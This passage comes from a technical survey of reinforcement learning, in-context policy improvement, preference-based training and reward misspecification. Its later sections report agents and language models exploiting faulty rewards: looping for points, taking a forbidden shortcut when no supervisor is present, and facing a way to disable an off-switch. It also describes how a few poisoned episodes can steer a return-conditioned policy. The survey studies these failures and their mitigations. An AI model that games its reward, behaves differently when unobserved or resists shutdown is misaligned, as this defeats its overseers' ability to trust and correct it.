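Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, show that a transformer can in principle do more than imitate. They construct an attention layer that adds past outputs to the network's internal state in proportion to their scores:

new state = old state + (η / N) · Σ score(i) · output(i)

N is the number of past outputs and η sets the step size. Subtracting the average score first turns scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so the layer moves the state away from the first output and towards the third. In a simplified model, this matches REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm that makes outputs more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. The construction proves that such weights exist, but not that real models have them.

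The experiments suggest that real models do something similar. Across five models, the correlation between an attempt's score and the change in its probability was between 0.49 and 0.74 on a reading test and a mathematics test. The correlation vanished when the researchers shuffled the scores. But their prompts listed attempts from the lowest score to the highest, and Kwon and colleagues found that the last position has a strong effect of its own. If the attempts stayed in their original order during the shuffle, position alone could explain both the correlation and its disappearance. Better evidence is that erasing the internal representation of the scores in the later layers sharply weakened the correlation. In longer runs, performance rose quickly and then levelled off within ten rounds.

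*Reward Is Enough* reports that when past attempts were randomly labelled 1 or 10, 29 per cent of the attention heads checked in Qwen3-32B gave significantly more weight to one label than the other, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. More of these heads favoured the low scores than the high ones. The model evidently registers the score, which Kwon and colleagues also accept, but this measurement does not show how much the score changes the answer.

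Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* that a single simplified attention layer, trained on enough histories from a policy-optimisation algorithm, reproduces that algorithm exactly on *bandits*, tasks that consist of repeated choices among the same few options. This is close to a proof of Algorithm Distillation for a simple model and task, but it doesn't cover a language model that never trained on such histories. For mathematics problems, they let the model assess its own answers and use a majority vote to steady the rewards, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

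### AlphaEvolve: letting ordinary code do the selecting

If models tend to copy what is in the prompt, one remedy is to include only good attempts. Kwon and colleagues found that prompts with the highest-scoring past attempts worked better than prompts with the lowest-scoring ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for discovering algorithms, bases its whole loop on this kind of selection.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system draws programs from a database, language models propose changes to them, and the evaluator compiles and scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, which the system uses to build later prompts. The system also selects for variety, for example by letting separate groups of programs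 evolve side by side, so that the database doesn't fill with near-copies of one solution.

The language model doesn't need to understand the scores, as long as some of the variations it produces are better than what it received. The evaluator scores the variations, and the ranking identifies the better ones. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with methods that retrain the model on each problem.

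In mathematics, the programs are often search procedures instead of answers. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator runs each program for a fixed time and scores the best construction the program finds. One call to the language model can then lead to a long search by ordinary code, which uses little compute.

This approach relies heavily on the evaluator. AlphaEvolve can't modify it, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), some candidate programs have raised their scores without solving anything, for instance by returning an unexpected data type that the evaluator mistakenly rewarded.

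## The same policies steered by human preferences

AlphaEvolve can't start until somebody has written an evaluator. When nobody can write one, people can still watch two attempts and pick the better one, and researchers have used such comparisons with several of the kinds of policy described so far. It is hard to tell how much worse a policy performs when comparisons replace a reward function. In some of the experiments, a program rather than a person generated the preference labels, using the reward function that the comparisons were meant to replace.

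### Atari games and simulated robots in 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took tasks with a known reward, hid that reward from the learner and used it only to score the result. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. A network r̂ learned from these choices to predict a reward for every step, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's total predicted reward as its score.

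A standard algorithm trained the policy to maximise r̂ while the contractors received new clips of its behaviour. The policies weren't sequence models, and the preferences affected them only during training. However, the experiment compares automatic rewards with human preferences on similar learners.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. A program also labeled clips using the hidden reward, and people's labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On the Atari games, which were harder, the program's labels matched or came close to the true reward on Pong and BeamRider but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. With 5,500 comparisons per game, people's labels mostly did as well as the program's or slightly worse. On Qbert, the policy trained on people's labels never got past the first level,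 perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

In Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's score. A player who moves at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so the score gives a beginner little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. For Ant, the four-legged robot, contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Their labels worked better than the program's, although the hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright.

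Human judgement may not explain all of this. Robots trained on 1,400 program-generated labels did slightly better than robots trained on the reward itself, even though the labels contained no information beyond the reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted network also assigns reward to whatever usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

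### Dividing one verdict among 200 steps

Decision Transformer needs a return-to-go at every step, which a comparison doesn't provide. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimated the returns-to-go from human preferences. Crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons of 200-step clips for each robot dataset. The researchers fitted reward networks to these choices, used the networks to give every recorded step a reward, and added up those rewards to get returns-to-go.

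The step rewards are the weak point because a choice between two clips depends on their total rewards, and many different step rewards give totals that fit the same choices. The example below, adapted from Tu and colleagues, has four recorded episodes: A–C–E, A–D–F, B–D–E and B–D–F.

| Move | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 1 |
| C to E | 2 | 2 |
| A to D | 0 | 0 |
| B to D | 2 | 0 |
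| D to E | 2 | 4 |
| D to F | 0 | 0 |

Suppose people preferred A–C–E to both A–D–F and B–D–F, and preferred B–D–E to both A–C–E and A–D–F. Both columns are consistent with all four choices. The wrong column fits them better because it puts A–C–E 3 points ahead of B–D–F instead of 1, which raises the probability of that choice from 73 to 95 per cent. But it assigns to the move from D to E 2 points that the player earned moving from B to D.

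A method based on value estimates, starting from A, would join A–D to D–E, predict 4 points and get 2. A return-conditioned policy, conditioned on a return of 3, the highest recorded from A, goes through C and gets 3. It avoids the error because it can't stitch episodes together, though this is a weakness when the rewards are right.

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, tries to keep this protection and still do some stitching. It trains a Decision Transformer together with a value network Q, and the policy minimises

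error in predicting the recorded actions − λ · Q(state, predicted action)

The weight λ starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy first learns which recorded episodes went well and later looks for better actions close to them. DTR also fits three reward networks and rescales their outputs before averaging them. This makes good and bad steps easier to tell apart without magnifying one network's mistakes.

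The table compares these results with the original Decision Transformer scores, which Chen and colleagues obtained using the true reward. All scores measure the true reward, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer, true reward | Decision Transformer, crowd labels | DTR, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 | 49.8 | 90.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 67.0 | 92.5 |
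| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.3 | 109.5 |
| Walker, medium | 74.0 | 71.4 | 86.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Average of all nine | 74.7 | 67.5 | 82.9 |

Replacing the reward with 2,000 comparisons lowered Decision Transformer's average score by about 7 points, though the runs come from different papers. DTR more than recovers those points, but it has a value network, which Decision Transformer lacks, so QT, the variant that adds value estimates, is a fairer comparison. QT averaged about 90 with the true reward in Yang and Zhang's results and 78 with crowd labels in Tu and colleagues' test, so DTR's 83 recovers less than half of that difference. Tu and colleagues' own chart, however, shows DTR about level with a version trained on the true reward.

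The scoring also favours the policies trained on the true reward. Tu and colleagues suspect that crowd workers disliked some ways of running that score well under HalfCheetah's reward. If so, a policy that ran the way people wanted would score lower.

DTR also takes away the user's choice of target score. It tries five targets, from half to twice the highest estimated return in the data, and carries out the action with the highest estimated value. Rewards in the units of the target are not available at test time. The reward networks could estimate them, but they are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and slow the system down, so DTR lowers the target by the same amount at every step, whatever the robot does.

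### Writing the desired score into a language model's prompt

Users can set the target reward for a language model trained with the same family of methods. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on people's comparisons and used it to score about 100,000 responses. They wrote each score into the prompt, just before the response, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the response. This is return conditioning with one reward per episode.

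Hu and colleagues rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5, but requesting a score of 5 worked best. When asked how to improve time management, the model gave a numbered list of advice if the requested score was 5, asked what the user needed to do if it was 0, and wrote an unrelated request for Python code if it was −5. The example shows that the requested score affects the response, but they don't report how closely the quality of responses follows it.

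The model was compared with others that used the same reward model in different ways. GPT-4 rated answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the prompt | 7.06 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |
| Starting model | 6.45 | – |
| Imitating only responses with above-average scores | 6.05 | 52.5 |
| Weighting responses by score | 5.62 | 89 |

Putting the score in the prompt worked as well as PPO with an eighth of the computing, although the PPO system was an early one that its builders had not fully optimised. Training the model to imitate only the good responses made it worse than it had been before training, whereas on the robot datasets this kind of filtering had roughly matched Decision Transformer. Hu and colleagues did little tuning, so a better cut-off for good responses might narrow the gap.

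A program can put a score of 5 into every prompt, but the people who compared responses determined what kind of response earns a 5. They judged helpfulness without considering whether the answers were true, and Hu and colleagues did the same when they ranked the models' answers by hand. One question asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The score-prompted model answered 200 million and cited a report, while the PPO model answered 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one answer is badly wrong, and GPT-4 praised the first for its detail.

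Other systems differ mainly in what the number represents. Quark (2022) sorts a model's outputs into bands by reward, marks each band with its own token and prompts the model with the top band's token at test time. One of its rewards measures repeated phrases, which takes no human judgement, while its toxicity score comes from a classifier trained on people's ratings. SteerLM (2023) uses separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts the scores of several reward models into the prompt, so a user can trade one quality against another without retraining, much as GenARM's users do by changing exponents.

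### Comparisons as examples in the prompt

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as Algorithm Distillation need rewards both during training and for every new task. Rewards are often ambiguous, hard to specify or hard to obtain, and they must mean the same thing in every task for the network to carry over what it has learned. Dong and colleagues therefore train a transformer that takes comparisons as input instead. For a new task, it receives at most three labelled episodes and acts on them without changing its weights.

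In one version, each label compares two actions in the same state. Training maximises

log σ(β · [log π(a⁺ | s, D) − λ · log π(a⁻ | s, D)])

where a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ the rejected one, and D the set of labelled examples in the prompt. With λ at 1, the network could satisfy the formula by making the rejected action very improbable and spreading its probability over other bad actions. A λ below 1 makes it concentrate on the preferred action. In the other version, each label compares two whole episodes. A transformer estimates step rewards from a labelled pair, and an ordinary in-context method learns from the estimates.

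The tests used a version of Dark Room, the grid with a hidden goal, and a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point. The main baseline, DPT, trains with the true rewards and with examples of the best action. DPT was generally best on the grid, though the step-by-step method matched it when the examples in the prompt were good. On the arm, the step-by-step method beat DPT throughout. Labels for whole episodes gave weaker results.

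A program generated all of these labels from the hidden reward. For single actions it used

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(A*(s, a) − A*(s, a′))

where A* is the advantage under the best possible policy. On the grid the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, but a label of this kind shows which way the goal lies from any square. A person would have to know how to solve the task already to give such labels reliably. The win over DPT therefore doesn't show that preferences teach more than rewards, because these preferences contained information that single rewards don't. Dong and colleagues also state that the arm observes its target position. If so, it had little need to infer the task from the labels.

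In a small pilot on the grid, language models served as labellers. Several open models did poorly, mostly because they miscounted visits to the goal, while GPT-4.1 labelled 100 pairs of episodes without a mistake by writing code to count the visits. But its prompt included the goal's location and how the reward worked, so GPT-4.1 was simply computing the reward.

### Ranking variations of a prompt

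A different use of preferences leaves the policy alone and adjusts its prompt. Prompt-DT, a version of Decision Transformer for many tasks, receives a few steps of a demonstration before its usual input, which show it which task to do. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking*, add random noise ξ to the numbers in this demonstration, run the policy with each variation and rank the results. The prompt x then moves towards the better ones:

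x ← x − η · average of (ξ of the worse variation − ξ of the better one)

The average covers every ranked pair, and η is the step size. Suppose one number in the prompt received noise of +0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, from the best variation to the worst. The three differences, worse minus better, are −0.7, −1.5 and −0.8. Their average is −1, so the number rises by η. The method needs only the order of the results, so a person could do the ranking.

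A program, not a person, ranked the variations by the reward they earned or by how well they predicted the actions in a few recorded episodes. The program had already calculated an exact value for each variation, so reducing the values to a ranking discarded information and saved no human labour. Hu and colleagues list a test with people as future work.

Across four sets of tasks, the average return rose from 445.3 to 450.3 when the program ranked by prediction, to 449.9 when it ranked by reward, and to 450.0 when the whole network was retrained. Tuning the prompt therefore works about as well as retraining and changes only about 0.03 per cent as many values, but neither did much for a policy that already performed well. The starting prompt mattered more. On a task where a robot must run at a set speed, final losses were about 42 for prompts that began as expert or middling demonstrations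 and about 50 for those that began as random behaviour.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

Program-generated labels also have an advantage over human ones because they can exactly follow the preference formula used by the learner. Under the usual formula, people are more likely to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In the coin game, a player on square 1 with two moves left can wait, which earns 0, or move right, which loses a point. If each clip shows only that one move, the formula gives "right" a 27 per cent chance of being preferred. Most people who know the game would choose "right", because it puts the large coin within reach.

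Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, contrast the usual formula with one based on *regret*:

regret of an action = best return possible before it − best return possible after choosing it

On square 1 the best possible return is 8. "Right" keeps it at 8, for a regret of 0, and "wait" cuts it to 0, for a regret of 8. A formula that compares regrets therefore makes "right" almost certain. If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they compare sums of rewards, it can fit their choice only by assigning a reward to the move to square 2, which counts the coin's value before the player has earned it.

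Researchers taught volunteers the complete reward function of a small delivery game and then asked them to compare routes. Although everyone had the same rewards in mind, their choices depended on how the researchers asked. In groups of about 40, showing each route's sum of rewards moved choices towards the usual formula, and showing its regret moved them towards regret. Training groups of 10 to calculate either quantity also shifted their choices towards it. In a new game, only the training in sums still had an effect. But volunteers without special training already followed regret more closely than the group trained in sums followed sums.

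Wording alone had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards sums, while asking about better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with chance events, a question designed to favour one formula significantly moved choices towards another. Each wording group had only 9 or 10 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

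Judging by regret could be an advantage in tasks that involve luck. In the gambling game where return conditioning went wrong, the small gamble has a regret of 3.5 whether it wins or loses. A person who knew the odds and judged the decision would reject the gamble even when it won, while a label based on the outcome would favor it. But the learning method has to treat the labels as judgments of decisions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that it isn't safe to assume people label that way.

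Even accurate labels can become a poor guide once a policy's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the fitted reward for Pong sometimes penalised losing points but did not reward scoring them, so the policy learned to repeat the same rally endlessly. Gathering labels throughout training avoids this but requires people to stay involved.

### Cost, speed, precision and reach

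| System | Source of the labels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games, 2017 | Contractors | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| DTR | Crowd workers | 2,000 per dataset |
| Score in a language model's prompt | People, through a reward model | More than 100,000 |
| Comparisons of single actions, hidden-goal grid | Program | Up to 8 million |
| Ranked prompts | Program | A small number of rankings |

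Human labels for a single task can be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The cost grows with the number of tasks. The hidden-goal grid had 80 training tasks with 1,000 episodes each and up to 100 labelled steps per episode. At 4 seconds per label, the labelling could take people almost 9,000 hours. Dong and colleagues argue that their approach spreads an ordinary labelling budget over many tasks, but their experiments don't test it on such a budget.

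Adapting a policy to a new goal also takes longer with human preferences. DTR needs new comparisons, then about two minutes to fit the reward networks and 10 hours to train and evaluate the policy, whereas Meta Motivo switched to a new reward function in about 10 seconds. The score-prompted language model responds immediately to a new target score, but only on the scale it was trained with. A user who wants shorter answers instead of more helpful ones would have to supply new labels and repeat the training.

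Comparisons are also less precise because they determine only differences between scores. A request for a score of 5 has meaning only on one reward model's scale, while a target return in a game is a number of points that anyone can check. Yang and Zhang could therefore measure how far each policy missed its targets. Hu and Tao's team could have scored the model's responses with their reward model and compared the results with the requested scores, but they published no such figures.

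The case for comparisons is strongest when people can recognise a goal on sight but can't easily write it down. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from another 800. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them, although it had trouble when the background changed. The researchers gave these labels themselves and knew exactly what behaviour they wanted, which hired contractors may not.

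## Hand-written rewards that measure the wrong thing

People use the comparisons in the previous section when nobody can write a reward function. Even when someone can write one, it sometimes measures something other than the goal. A policy trained on such a reward, or steered with it at test time, can score very well while doing something useless.

### A boat that never finished the race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not for getting further around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong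 way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players, which is more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as *reward shaping*, which means rewarding steps toward a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe if the bonus depends only on the change in some measure of progress, because moving back then subtracts the bonus that moving forward added, and a full circle adds nothing. Targets that reappear break this rule because the agent can collect the same points on every circle.

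### Larger networks, lower true scores

The boat is a single anecdote. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, also with trained agents. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and tracked a separate true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

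Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road. In one traffic task, the network controlled cars that had to join a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose ten cars all travel at 20 metres per second after one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the other nine speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

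The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size. A test on a small network would not have revealed the problem. Checking the correlation between proxy and true rewards would not have revealed it either, because the correlation was positive in most of the tasks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

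Some faulty rewards did no harm. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. One of the five failures is debatable. The larger insulin-dosing networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the researchers defined the true goal as lowering the patient's total cost.

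### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles that researchers designed in 2017 to test reinforcement-learning agents. In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted them to text for language models. Five of the nine puzzles have a proxy reward that differs from a hidden true score:

- **Absent Supervisor** has a shortcut through a forbidden square. The proxy penalises it only when a supervisor is present, and the true score always does.
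- **Boat Race** gives points for crossing arrow squares, and the goal is to complete laps.
- **Tomato Watering** contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered.
- **Safe Interruptibility** has a square where the agent may be shut down, and a way to disable the off-switch.
- **Sokoban** requires pushing a box, which can get stuck for good.

Four models played 100 episodes of each puzzle, with at most 50 moves per episode. The table gives the average proxy score followed by the average true score.

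| Puzzle | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
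| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow square, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The Qwen model's high true score in Safe Interruptibility was accidental, because it misidentified the shutdown square as an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao's prompts showed only the grid, the model's symbol, the possible moves and the last few steps, with no mention of a reward or a goal. They call the results reward hacking, but a model can't pursue a proxy it knows nothing about. The table shows only that the models' default behaviour often suits the proxy better than the true goal. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its true score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This was the most helpful change they tried, but the model still scored far below Qwen3-235B-Thinking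 without that instruction.

Their training experiments are a better test, because there the proxy did shape the behaviour. They trained four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the proxy rewards of four puzzles. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In Boat Race, the two largest models converged on the back-and-forth trick, with a proxy score of about 22 and a true score near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model started at about −63 on both scores and reached about 40 on the proxy and 25 on the true score. Training on the proxy therefore improved the true score by about 88 points, but it also opened a gap of about 15 points between the two scores.

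The researchers then tried several standard remedies during training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for single steps instead of whole episodes | Same outcome |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | Delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it |
| History of 10 steps instead of 2 | Same outcome |
| Small bonus for varied output | Same outcome |
| Bonus ten times as large | Incoherent output |

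They attribute these failures to a lack of exploration, in which a competent model finds a rewarding trick at once and never tries the intended route. This explanation fits Boat Race, where a model that has found the trick gains little by switching. Completing laps earned Qwen3-235B-Thinking about 24 points on the proxy, hardly more than the trick earns. The explanation is less convincing for Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut earns more proxy reward when the supervisor is away, so even a model that explored every route would have good reason to take it.

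### When the recordings contain an exploit

All these agents could try different actions and keep whatever scored well. A return-conditioned policy trained on fixed recordings does not search this way, so whether it exploits a fault in the reward depends largely on the recordings.

Suppose there are 1,000 recorded episodes, and in 10 of them the player exploited a fault in the scoring and got 100 points. Another 9 episodes reached 100 honestly. A policy that imitates all the data exploits the fault 1 per cent of the time. If the user asks for 100 points, only 19 episodes match:

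P(exploit | return 100) = 10 / (10 + 9) ≈ 0.53

The request makes the exploit about 53 times as likely. This increase follows from the same Bayes formula as the bias toward lucky gambles in an earlier section, with a scoring fault in place of luck. If the user asks for 60 points instead, and no exploiting episode scored 60, the policy never uses the exploit.

The example assumes that every episode starts from the same situation, that the network has learned the proportions exactly, and that it responds to the exact target. It also assumes that the user runs the policy once rather than picking the best of many attempts, which the next section covers.

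A learner that maximises the score, by contrast, has no reason to prefer either way of playing when both score 100. But if the exploit scored 120, with the same relative advantage the lagoon had over human play, the learner would use it every time once it found it. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 120 would do the same, because only the exploiting episodes have that score. With a target of 100, it would copy the 9 honest episodes.

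If no recorded behavior exploits a fault in the reward, a return-conditioned policy has no example to copy. It could still produce the exploit by chance when its target return lies outside the data. Controllers that take a reward function as a prompt have less protection, because they are trained to find actions better than the recorded ones.

Chen and colleagues warned in the Decision Transformer paper that, because the model generates behaviour to match a desired return, malicious reward design could lead to unintended behaviour, and recordings from questionable sources could add harmful biases. The example above shows that this would take little tampering. Somebody who added 10 bad episodes to 990 genuine ones and labelled them with a return of 100 would control more than half of what the policy does when a user asks for 100.

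### Asking for a good but not extreme return

An obvious precaution is to ask for a return that is good but not the best in the data. A simple bound shows when this helps. The exploiting episodes that match a target can't outnumber all the exploiting episodes, so

P(exploit | target) ≤ P(exploit) / P(target)

where P(target) is the share of recorded episodes with that return. For 100 points the bound is 0.01 / 0.019, or 53 per cent, which the policy actually reaches. If 200 episodes scored 60, the bound for that target is 0.01 / 0.2, or 5 per cent, even if every exploit happened to score 60. A moderate target is therefore safer mainly because it is usually more common.

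Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, presented at a 2016 workshop, uses the same principle. It ranks the actions of a trusted source, such as a human player, by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the source. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the source, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked.

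| Method | Episodes copied | Exploits among them | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Target return of 100 | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| Target return of 60 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Setting a target of 100 is the same as using a quantilizer with q = 0.019. Imitating the best 10 per cent of the data, which Chen and colleagues used as a baseline for Decision Transformer, is close to a 0.1-quantilizer. A target of 60 does better than the quantilizer here because it excludes the top of the ranking, where the exploits are, but it also excludes the honest episodes that scored more than 60.

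The precaution can fail in several ways:

- **Exploits may earn moderate scores.** If all 10 exploits scored 60 along with only 10 honest episodes, asking for 60 would produce the exploit half of the time, while asking for 100 would avoid it.
- **The policy may miss its target.** Low targets can be especially hard to hit, as in the maze demonstration described earlier.
- **The match may come later in the episode.** Decision Transformer matches the return-to-go, not the episode's total. A player might earn 60 points honestly and then 40 through the exploit. A policy with a target of 60 that has earned 20 by the same point also has 40 to go, so it may copy the exploit from there.

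Users also don't normally know which returns the exploits earned. If they did, they could delete those episodes.

### When quantilizers are safe

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the quantilizer's guarantee holds. He splits the true value of an action into the proxy score and a hidden part that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part averages at worst −k in the recordings. If it is never positive, so that the proxy can overstate an action's value but not understate it, then

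average true value ≥ average proxy score of the chosen actions − k / q

and no other method has a better guarantee. If each exploit in the example has a hidden cost of 100 points, the average cost in the recordings is k = 1, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 10 points to it. That is exactly what it loses when 10 per cent of its episodes are exploits.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be positive. Suppose 100 of the low-scoring episodes each do 10 points of good that the proxy misses. This cancels the harm from the 10 exploits, so the average hidden cost in the recordings is zero. But the quantilizer drops the low scorers and keeps the exploits, so it still loses 10 points. Carey proves that only plain imitation has any guarantee if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited. If losses are limited and gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation,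 never from a quantilizer in between.

Carey also shows that adding an imitation term to a reward doesn't give the same protection as a quantilizer. A policy that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two may choose one that people almost never take, with no limit on the hidden loss. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore doesn't cover QT, the Decision Transformer variant with a value bonus.

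Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes a fresh choice at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Choosing once among whole episodes avoids this compounding. Return conditioning also avoids it in a deterministic task, as long as the target falls by exactly the reward earned. Methods that set a new target at every step may not.

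Carey's experiments used three tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The data came from 380 human games. In all three tasks, quantilizers had higher true scores than an agent trained to maximise the proxy. Only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on a hopping robot, was clearly better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for Video Pinball. These results are better evidence for staying close to human play than for quantilizing.

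*When to use quantilization*, an online essay, adds that the method suits tasks where doing modestly better than a human demonstrator is enough. Quantilizers and moderate targets will both be of little use to someone who needs a result far better than any recorded player achieved.

### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field spend an hour designing a reward function this way.

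The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added other rewards or penalties.

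More than half of them (53 per cent) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. The main cause was that people scored each state by how good it seemed and forgot that the rewards add up. One participant gave these values:

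| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks sensible. Most steps there earn 0.3 points, a steady source of reward like the one the boat found in the lagoon. An agent that leaves may become thirsty on the way and lose a point at every step until it gets back.

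Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's early reward scored 138,092 over all of training with one algorithm, but their final reward scored 1,031.

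This matters for test-time steering because the score a user requests then includes bonuses that were added to speed up another algorithm's learning. The study covers only one simple task with mostly student participants, so its percentages may not carry over to professional projects. But real tasks require setting many more than four numbers, which creates more chances for error.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

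*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted instead of as the goal itself. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they had in mind:

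P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true return of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible true reward. Since the design setting had no lava, a true reward that punishes lava explains the engineer's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but is fairly sure about grass.

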